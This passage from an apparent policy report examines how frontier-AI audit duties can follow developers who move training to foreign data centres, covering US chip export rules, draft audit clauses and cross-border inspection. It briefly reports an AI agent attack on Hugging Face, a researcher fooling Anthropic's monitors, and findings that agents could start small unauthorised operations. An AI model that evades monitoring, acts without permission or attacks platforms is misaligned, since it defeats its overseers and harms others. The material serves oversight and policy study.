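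| Compute provider | A customer's move between the provider's own sites | The customer's switch to a provider outside the law | Fines; conditions in licences and leases |
| Chips | Resale, leasing and a change of user | A switch to chips outside the law | Export licences; loss of future supplies |
| Access to a market | Any move by a company that still sells there | Keeping the model for internal use; leaving the market | A ban on sales; fines based on turnover |

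A duty on the developer and its group suits Tarn's case best, because the same people still controlled the work after the move and their home regulator can still fine them.

A duty attached to the model could still apply after the whole company is sold, but the law would have to define when an updated model becomes a new one. Duties attached to providers and chips are most useful when the developer discloses nothing. A data centre operator in Malaysia may have no office in the United States and little fear of an American fine, but it will want to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, so audit conditions on chip sales could still influence it.

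### The US rule on remote access to chips

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, released a rule under which a duty continues to apply to AI chips after a data centre has installed them. The rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

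The rule only controls access to chips, so a licensed developer could comply without running any safety tests on its model. But the rule's drafters had to write a duty that would still apply when customers change providers, countries or corporate structures, and an audit law needs the same kind of duty.

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, certain companies with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing. A chip's TPP is its rated speed in teraFLOP per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s exceed the threshold.

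The US Commerce Department's export rule for advanced AI chips covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or any of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo. China is the main target, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese developer counts as Chinese. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. This provision could reach a company that Alibaba had financed but did not own, which an ownership search alone would clear.

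**Linked data centres.** Computing at several sites counts together if a network joins them and they share work and data as one system. AnJie Broad, a Chinese law firm, says in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that common ownership isn't enough. A customer could therefore rent 700 H100s at each of ten separate sites, 7,000 in total, and stay below the threshold at every one. If the customer later joined the sites for a single training run, they might become linked, but the operators wouldn't necessarily know. AnJie Broad also finds it unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's covered customers together. An audit law should count everything that one corporate group rents, whether or not the sites are linked.

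BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer of the chips, even if nobody moves them. For example, a data centre in Johor that bought chips to serve local banks would need authorisation before renting 1,000 of them to ByteDance two years later. The duty to get authorisation falls on whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the original supplier ships without a licence, it must tell its customer about this duty in writing.

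An audit law could use this clause almost unchanged. It works like a right of way, which binds each new owner of the land. If an operator first used its chips for a large training run in the chips' third year of use, it would have to report the run, even though the building and the chips had not changed.

**Customer-check records.** To show that it did not know about a restricted use, a supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership and control. If the data centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

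The records are still a company's account of its own customers. The 2024 proposal for cloud companies at least let the department request an audit of a provider's procedures for identifying customers. An audit law that borrowed the presumption should also have auditors repeat a sample of the checks, because a forged ownership chart would otherwise pass the audit.

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips are for. To use the exemption for American recipients, suppliers must file monthly reports that include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the total processing performance (TPP) (National Law Review, 2026). An audit regulator could build much of its list of chips from such reports, but the reports would not include who rents the chips afterwards.

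Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to covered companies have 90 days to get a licence. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) reports that BIS guidance issued on 1 December sets the deadline at 17 February 2027. AnJie Broad warns that operators must have the licence by then and that a pending application is not enough. Chinese firms had reportedly hurried to reserve foreign capacity just before the rule came out, but signing early may have gained them only three months. An audit law could deter a similar rush by also giving existing arrangements a short deadline instead of a permanent exemption.

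Two exclusions weaken the rule. Computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as one that ranks products in an online shop, needs no licence if the supplier files a report. But the same chips could train a language model at night, and only someone who reconciled the usage logs would find out. The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them were never exported, so Chinese developers could rent computing there instead, as Tan warned.

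### How low the threshold is

The table below compares the threshold with Tarn's cluster and the five Chinese projects described earlier. It uses National Law Review's figure of 36,000 TPP for a B200 and treats every Blackwell chip as a B200.

| Cluster | Chips | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Aolani Cloud, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 1,296 million | 108 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
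| Moonshot, Europe (talks) | 8,000 | 288 million | 24 |
| ByteDance, Indonesia (talks) | 7,000 | 252 million | 21 |
| Tarn's rented H100s | 10,000 | 158 million | 13 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |

All five Chinese projects are well above the threshold. Tarn's cluster is too, but the rule would not apply to it unless Tarn had a Chinese parent or was training for a Chinese company.

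A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed would need almost 11 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or more than five years at 8-bit precision. BIS set the threshold this low because it wants to limit Chinese companies' access to computing in general, including for fine-tuning and serving users. An audit regime that used this threshold would cover many customers who could never train a frontier model.

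A better audit threshold is based on the compute needed for a training run. About 4,000 H100s, with a combined 63 million TPP, can reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year at 8-bit precision. Halving this to guard against a run split between two providers gives about 32 million TPP, or 2,000 H100s. For the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the same calculation gives 200 H100s, far below the American export threshold.

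TPP has the advantage that a provider can calculate it from its inventory without knowing anything about the customer's work. But it measures computing speed rather than total computation, so a customer that rents 758 H100s for a weekend has the same TPP as one that keeps them for a year. Providers should therefore also report the length of each rental.

### Earlier American rules

The Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for 18 close allies and limits for most other countries. Small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year would have needed no licence. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said it did so because the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and harmed diplomatic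 relations, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). The November 2026 rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule.

Two ideas from the "diffusion" rule would still be useful for audits. A trusted company could have obtained one authorisation for all its data centres, instead of one for each. In return, it would have had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A company can't show that it meets such a limit on its chips without counting all of them, so a large move abroad would appear in its figures.

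The Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. This duty attached to the model, so it would have applied when a developer trained domestically and sent the finished weights to a foreign site. BIS removed this control too.

Another forerunner is a BIS rule from October 2023 that requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Many companies took the "entity" to be the buyer of the chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now maintains the rule always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company used more than 50% of the computing. BIS has invited companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

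That is a poor way to create a duty. BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, so a cloud company could have read the rules carefully, followed that advice and still been in violation. If lawmakers want an audit duty to cover rented computing, they should say so in the text from the start.

BIS's legal authority is also in doubt. American export law was written for goods, software and technology, and WilmerHale questions whether it lets the bureau control a service that a foreign company provides from a foreign building. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would grant this power explicitly. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) on the technology company Introl's blog, but it has not become law. If a court ruled against BIS, the clauses on changes of use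 and existing rentals would be most at risk, because they apply when nothing is being shipped.

### Early effects and the shift to Chinese chips

It is too soon to measure the rule's effects. Lin cites a Reuters report of 26 November that GLM-5.5, the next large model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was behind schedule. One source said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases, now about six months, could grow to more than a year if the company lost all its foreign computing.

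These are forecasts from unnamed people, and the rule can't explain all the delay. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, so most of the training should have been over before the rule took effect. Operators can also continue their existing rentals until February. Anthropic and OpenAI had also been blocking what they called unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects those measures to slow updates to existing models first, and the limits on remote computing to affect the large pretraining runs for new ones. If he is right, the rule's main effect will come later.

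The rule may also push Chinese developers towards chips that they can use without US approval. Zhipu and DeepSeek have already been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. If a developer trains on those chips in China, there is no American supplier to question it, and it doesn't hold an American licence that could be revoked.

In theory, US law applies even to Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that they were probably designed or made with American technology and without the necessary licence. Anyone who uses them anywhere therefore "risks violating" US export rules, according to Mondaq (2025). That risk could deter a cloud company in Malaysia that also buys from Nvidia or borrows from American banks, but it is unlikely to deter a data centre in China.

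A stronger reply is that Chinese chips can't yet replace what the rule takes away. Paul Triolo, a consultant Lin quoted, said China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with leading American models to widen at first, though he thinks the change could eventually make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

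An audit duty alone would give developers much less reason to change chips, because switching would mean adapting their software and accepting weaker hardware. But export controls may lead them to switch anyway, and auditors would then lose the evidence and leverage that American chips provide. A duty tied to American chips will therefore work less well as Chinese chips improve, so a regulator should not rely on it alone.

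### Clauses for an audit law or contract

The clauses below put duties on both the developer's group and its providers. They are plain-language drafts, and a lawyer would need to add definitions and penalties. A "covered model" is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, counting all later training, or one trained largely on the outputs of such a model.

1. **All sites:** The audit covers every place where the developer, or anyone working for it, trains, tests, stores or runs a covered model. It makes no difference who owns the site or who made the chips.
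2. **Affiliates included:** "The developer" includes every company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same controlling owner, directly or through other companies. A company that takes over a covered model or an unfinished training run also takes over the audit duty.
3. **Notice before a move:** The developer tells its auditor and the regulator at least 30 days before it starts work on a covered model with a new provider, at a new site or through a different group company. In an emergency, it may give notice within three days after starting.
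4. **Rights passed down:** The developer may use a provider for this work only if the provider lets the auditor inspect the site and see its records of chips, customers and usage. The provider must obtain the same rights from anyone whose chips or building it uses.
5. **Change of use:** A provider reports to the regulator when one customer group gains access to more than 32 million TPP across all the provider's sites, even if the chips were already there.
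6. **Records:** The developer and its providers keep these records for five years after the work ends, including when a lease ends early.
7. **Refusal:** If a company won't answer the auditor's questions about a site, the auditor reports the site as unaudited. The developer may not describe the model as audited until someone resolves the matter.

The notice period must give auditors enough time to act without holding up developers' business. Aolani's planned cluster could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 36 days, so a notice that arrived a month after the start would leave auditors less than a week to watch the training. A developer could reasonably object that good chips sometimes become available with only a few days' warning. The emergency exception allows for this, but the regulator should publish how often each developer uses it.

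Clause 5 covers a developer that does not notify the regulator, since the regulator can compare the developer's notices with the providers' reports. The threshold applies to each provider's total for the whole customer group, so splitting a cluster across ten of one provider's sites would not hide it. Splitting it across ten providers still could, unless the regulator used a lower threshold and added the reports together.

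Most of these terms could go into contracts before any law requires them. Katten already advises data centres to write export-control terms into customer contracts, including limits on resale and rights to audit customers, suspend service and end the contract. It also recommends counting the computing each customer group uses across linked sites. A cloud company that has drafted such terms would need only modest changes to admit a safety auditor.

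Lenders could help enforce the terms, because a data centre that loses customers or chip supplies may be unable to repay its loan. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises lenders to consider licensing risks when they choose whom to finance and set loan terms. If an audit law let the regulator suspend a provider, lenders would have the same reason to check that the provider was admitting auditors.

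A contract can't bind a company that hasn't signed it, though. Tarn's auditors could hold Tarn to clause 2, but they would have no claim of their own against a sister company that refused to open its files. Existing leases are another obstacle, since some that Chinese customers have signed last five to seven years. A law could give providers a fixed period to amend them, as BIS did with its 90 days, but renegotiating auditors' access with several subcontractors may take longer.

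Export licences offer another way to pass audit rights down. A January 2026 rule allows American suppliers to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China only if a third party in the United States tests them first (Federal Register, 2026). That test covers only the chips' performance, but a government could similarly refuse to license chip exports to a foreign data centre until the centre admits auditors.

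### Testing the clauses on three moves

Suppose that the clauses are law in Tarn's home country, and that Tarn is not Chinese and has no Chinese customers. The table compares what the clauses would achieve with what the US chip rule would do.

| Move | US chip rule | Draft clauses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn rents a foreign site | No limit on Tarn's use | Auditors get notice, access and records | Tarn hides the site; foreign law blocks access |
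| A foreign affiliate rents it | Same | Same, because the affiliate counts as part of Tarn | A joint venture or spin-off falls outside the definition |
| The provider uses non-US chips | No supplier checks | Tarn's duties continue | Less outside evidence; legal risk for American auditors |

**A rented foreign site.** The small cloud company owns 5,000 of Tarn's 10,000 chips and leases the rest from another firm. Under clause 4, Tarn needs the cloud company to agree to an audit, and the cloud company needs the same agreement from that firm. If the firm refuses, Tarn must either find another provider or use only the 5,000 chips that auditors can examine, which would lengthen the run from 90 days to 180. If chips were scarce, Tarn would be tempted to use the leased chips anyway, so the penalty has to be worse for Tarn than a 90-day delay.

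**A foreign affiliate.** Clause 2 covers Tarn's subsidiary whatever its revenue or country. It may not cover a joint venture in which Tarn holds 40% and a local investor holds 60%, because Tarn may not control the venture. The US Affiliates Rule of September 2025, explained in Mondaq's *BIS Publishes 50% 'Affiliates Rule'* (2025), extended restrictions on certain listed companies to any company in which they together owned at least 50%. An audit law with the same test would cover a venture in which Tarn and another audited developer held 30% each, but not Tarn's 40% venture with the local investor.

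A company can always stay just below an ownership threshold. Clause 1 adds a second test by covering sites used by "anyone working for" the developer. If the joint venture trains the model for Tarn, the site is under audit even though Tarn owns only 40%. If the venture trains a model for itself and Tarn only receives a share of the profits, the clauses don't cover it. A spin-off that takes over an unfinished run remains under audit, but one that starts a new model may not, at least until that model exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

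**A provider that uses non-US chips.** Suppose the cloud company replaces its Nvidia chips with Huawei's. Clause 1 applies regardless of who made the chips, so Tarn must still give notice and admit auditors. The auditors lose some outside evidence because they can no longer check the site against Nvidia's sales records or American export reports, but they could still use electricity records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If that requirement covers every manufacturer's chips, the disclosures would replace some of the lost evidence.

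American auditors would also face a legal problem, because BIS's guidance warns against using Ascend chips, and repeating part of a training run on them might count as use. The guidance exempts anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities, but checking a developer's training records is a different purpose. The auditors would need written permission from BIS or would have to leave this test to a non-American firm, which might face the same risk.

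In all three cases, the home regulator can still penalise Tarn. It could not penalise a foreign developer that trained on Chinese chips in its own country and kept the model for internal use. For an audit to happen there, the developer's own government would have to order or allow it.

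## Auditing across borders with few auditors

Tarn's home government can fine Tarn for keeping auditors out of its foreign data centre, but it can't send inspectors there unless the host country agrees. Even then, the operator may owe its customers confidentiality, the host may distrust the auditors, and there may be no auditors available.

### Obstacles between an auditor and a foreign site

International law generally bars officials from using their powers in another state without that state's consent. When American officials visited Megaspeed in 2025, Singaporean police went with them. Private auditors have more freedom, because a data centre can invite them in like any other contractor. But they can't compel anyone to answer questions, and the host government can stop the visit.

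A powerful country can put pressure on a reluctant host. Under the American chip rule of November 2026, the Commerce Department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or additions to its trade blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). A smaller country can't threaten much, so it would have to offer something in return, such as a copy of the audit.

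An operator that lets auditors in may still be unable to show them its records. Most Malaysian data centre operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, an analyst said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). New leases can make an exception for auditors, but national law is harder to work around. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

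Software can sometimes send test results across a border without sending the data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties could inspect the code before it ran on private data from several organisations. Harack thinks the protected hardware this method uses is probably good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on it to keep state secrets from American or Chinese hackers. The method also can't count the chips in a building, so someone still has to visit to do that.

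The developer and the host government both have to trust that visitor. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to access public AI models, and that others later probed its systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, but a small organisation that holds secrets from several developers is an obvious target. A host government may suspect a foreign auditor of spying. Pairing foreign auditors with local ones would ease that suspicion, though it would take more people.

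### Who could do the work in late 2026

METR had around 35 employees when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent rather than money. It was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to its *Updates*. At the top advertised salary, that would pay about 140 people for a year, four times the earlier headcount, if none of it went to offices or computing.

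The table shows what auditors have recently been able to do with small teams.

| Auditor and developer | Subject | People and time |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six people, from October 2026 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers' intentions | Six people, four months |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Weaknesses in the monitoring of AI agents | Two people, three weeks |
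| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | The attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face | Three people, six days |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks |

METR's team at Anthropic has access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The team has six people, about a sixth of METR's 35. At six people each, the five largest developers would need 30, nearly all of METR's staff.

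Some security professionals think six is far too few. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, a comparison Anthropic had also made.

A small team can still answer a narrow question well. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR also assessed the most capable internal models of four developers in a single exercise. It concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small operation without permission but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. That exercise covered how agents behave and how companies monitor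 them, and accounting for every chip in the companies' data centres is a much larger job.

Secrecy rules could stretch these teams further. Developers and evaluators have discussed barring staff embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*. An expert in usage logs whom each developer needed for only two months a year might then be limited to one company instead of rotating among several.

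### Who controls what auditors publish

Two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports. Ten days later, Anthropic agreed that METR could publish without its approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators with less access have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit that does narrow reviews, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

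Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, thezvi reports. If OpenAI won't confirm, Apollo may say so. If a Tarn engineer told auditors about the foreign chips under the same terms and Tarn wouldn't confirm it, the auditors could report that Tarn had declined to confirm something, but they couldn't name the site until they found other evidence.

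Employees may also hesitate to speak to auditors. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The public statements don't show who is right. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, which would make audits harder whatever the reason for the dismissals. An audit law could help by listing the information that staff may always give an auditor.

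Auditors can depend on developers even without taking their money. METR says it hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. METR and Redwood told Reuters that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their Hugging Face report, but they stood by its findings.

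*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a shared fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of capital spending on AI would be about $10–50 million for a large company. Developers could no longer threaten to withhold an auditor's fee, but they could still withhold access unless auditors had a legal right of entry.

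### What auditors need besides time

Auditors can run some tests without a visit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far more test questions or more computing can make up for an auditor's poor access to a model. Their study measures what an audit needs in these resources, not in money or staff. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many answers it received and how large it was.

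| Task | Outputs only | With access to the model's inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Quite accurate with 100 queries and a large auditing network | Little improvement |
| Detect that a developer has returned the answer to a different question | 0.50, the same as guessing | About 0.69 on average |
| Detect a language model's lies | 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts | 0.92 with 100 transcripts; 0.98 with 3,000 |

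Each score is the chance that the auditing network rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. For lie detection, access to one inner layer helped slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts, and access to further layers added almost nothing.

The test with substituted answers is the most relevant one for a foreign site. If Tarn let its auditors question the new model only over the internet, it could pass their questions to a safer model, and they might have no way to tell. The experiment used tiny models with five inputs, so its exact scores won't carry over to a frontier model. But it gives auditors a good reason to ask for access to the machine that produces the answers.

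When Goyal and colleagues tested their lie detectors on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For some kinds of lies, more access to the model made the results worse. An auditor with full access therefore still needs time to design varied tests.

### Five deep audits or twenty light ones

Suppose a regulator has $12 million a year, enough for 40 auditors at $300,000 each. A deep audit that takes eight people would cost $2.4 million, which is between Brundage and colleagues' estimates for AAL-2 and AAL-3. A light audit that takes two people would cost $600,000, the top of their range for AAL-1.

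Twenty developers together carry out 100 units of activity that auditors should examine. The five largest have 16 units each, and the other fifteen share 20. During the year, developers open four new sites with five units each. The regulator can spend its whole budget auditing the original sites or keep some auditors free for the new ones.

The last column assumes that a deep audit finds 60% of serious breaches and a light one 15%, and that breaches are equally common everywhere.

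| Plan | Coverage before the new sites | Coverage after | New units audited | Breaches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five deep audits | 80% | 67% | 0 of 20 | 40% |
| Twenty light audits | 100% | 83% | 0 of 20 | 13% |
| Four deep audits, one light audit, six auditors in reserve | 80% | 79% | 15 of 20 | 36% |

The twenty light audits have the best coverage but find the fewest breaches, so a regulator that reported only coverage would choose the worst plan. Each light audit would have to find at least 48% of breaches for the twenty together to match the five deep audits.

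Keeping six auditors in reserve raises post-move coverage from 67% to 79%, but auditors find slightly fewer breaches because one large developer gets a light audit instead of a deep one. They would find more with the reserve only if breaches were more than 3.2 times as common per unit at the new sites. That is plausible if developers move sensitive work to avoid auditors, but much less so if they just need more chips. A regulator could start with a small reserve and enlarge it if early visits find serious problems.

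These results depend on hiring 40 people. At METR's top advertised salary, the budget would pay for only 23, enough for two deep audits. The reserve also has to arrive in time, and negotiating permission to enter could take longer than the 36-day training run that ByteDance's planned cluster could complete.

### Sharing audits and auditors

Because there are so few auditors, the best argument for mutual recognition is that it reduces the number needed. If four countries each sent two auditors to the same 20 developers, they would need 160 people, but only 40 if they accepted one another's audits.

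But countries require auditors to check different things. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, which doesn't establish that the developer reduced systemic risks as EU law requires. A developer could also choose the country with the most lenient auditors. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this danger with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. It would be safer for countries to accept one another's evidence, such as chip counts and usage logs, and draw their own conclusions from it.

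Governments could also accredit auditors jointly, doing across borders what California's register and the FRONTIER Act's licences would do domestically. A host government that had helped to vet an auditor would have less reason to suspect that auditor of spying. Koivula and Tlaie also want formal accreditation, along with regular rotation of assessors who work with a single company.

But giving every government a veto would shrink the pool of auditors. If four governments each rejected a fifth of candidates independently, only 41% would remain, or about 14 people from an organisation of 35. Accreditation doesn't produce new auditors, so governments would need to pay for training before imposing strict entry tests.

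### Malaysia's disclosure plan

A host country can collect the information itself, without admitting foreign inspectors. It controls permits and can reach operators that have no business abroad.

Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their power use and chip imports. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that the government also needed to know where each site was and which companies were behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, and 55 of them have begun operating.

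Twelve days later, the minister narrowed the plan to chips under US export controls, The Straits Times reported. If Tarn's cloud company replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei's, the new ones would probably not appear in the disclosures. The government expects to bring a data centre bill to parliament in 2027.

The ministry is starting with very little data. Malaysia has restricted exports of American AI chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Yet on 1 December 2026, Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reported that he asked Washington for a list of buyers. The monthly reports that American suppliers must now file could provide part of that list if the United States agreed to share them.

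Operators may not know much more, because many rent out space and power to tenants who install their own machines. Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix was such a tenant, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. A disclosure law that applies only to the building's owner could therefore miss both the chips and the people using them.

Electricity figures can't fill that gap. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption to catch AI* lists an H100 at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000. Seven megawatts of chip power could therefore supply 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, and the B200s would have about 60% more processing performance. The minister didn't say whether operators would report serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites. If Malaysia required both, and also made tenants name their large customers, it could give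 foreign auditors most of what they need to trace a run like Tarn's.

### Port inspection of foreign ships

A country can also refuse to admit a product until its owner accepts an inspection. Ports have done this with ships for decades. The country whose flag a ship flies is formally responsible for its safety, but many owners register ships in countries that the ships rarely visit.

Under the Paris Memorandum of 1982, maritime authorities in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. Inspectors visit high-risk ships every five or six months and low-risk ones every two or three years. They carry out roughly 17,000 inspections a year and detain about 3–4% of the ships until the owners correct serious faults. Authorities can ban ships that are repeatedly detained from the region's ports. Under the main shipping treaties, ports must not treat ships from countries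 outside the treaty more favourably than ships from member countries, so an owner can't escape the rules by registering a ship elsewhere.

AI regulators could copy the shared database, the risk-based timetable and the equal treatment of outsiders. A group of countries could bar Tarn from selling its model until it let auditors into the site where the model was trained, and one visit would be enough for the whole group.

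The comparison with ships is weaker for the inspection itself. Inspectors can examine a ship's engine and hull in port, but a model can reach customers in a region while its training site stays abroad. Auditors who arrived after training would depend on records. A model that a developer uses only internally would escape inspection altogether, as does a ship that never enters the region's ports.

### American access to Chinese audit firms

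Inspectors have gained access to foreign audit files before because companies risked losing a market. Firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, wherever those firms are based, must accept inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. For years, China didn't give the board full access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

In 2020, when more than 200 Chinese companies were listed in the US, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act bans US trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can't inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened this to two years.

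The board and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement in August 2022. More than 30 of the board's staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, where they examined eight audits by two firms. The staff chose the audits themselves, saw complete files and interviewed the people responsible. In December, the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time.

The inspections were worth the effort because in seven of the eight audits, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The work was slow, taking about 34 staff-weeks per audit reviewed, including some time spent on investigations. The two firms audited about 40% of the US-listed companies with Chinese or Hong Kong auditors, measured by market value.

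The threat probably worked because it had a deadline and refusal would have hurt companies that Beijing wanted to protect. But five large state-owned companies announced in August 2022 that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, though they cited costs and low trading volumes. An AI developer that doesn't need American customers or investors could also leave the American market.

Access can also lapse. The board can reverse its finding whenever China obstructs an inspection, and the 2022 results don't establish that inspectors still had full access in 2026. AI auditors would also find it harder to arrange inspections in a neutral place, because Chinese firms could make their files available in Hong Kong, but nobody can move 10,000 working chips to another city.

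### Inspection by treaty and what states have agreed

Only a treaty could give inspectors the right to enter the data centres of a developer that sells nothing abroad, including one that belongs to a government. But states may be reluctant to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Routine visits that need no accusation would probably be easier to carry out.

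Governments have not yet agreed to inspections. Jefferson Public Radio reported, citing Finland's foreign ministry, that nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement in 2026 calling for independent AI evaluations. The statement can help a government that wants to pass an audit law, but it doesn't oblige anyone to open a data centre. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, thinks that mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence to make the largest developers follow the statement's guidelines. They would be using market access as leverage, with a larger combined market than any of them has alone.

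After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. An incident channel lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong. Auditors would need a separate agreement before they could examine a training run in the other country.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects that an international framework for evaluations will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one. Tarn's home and host governments could start with a smaller agreement that sets in advance which auditors may enter, how soon after a request, and what records they may take home.
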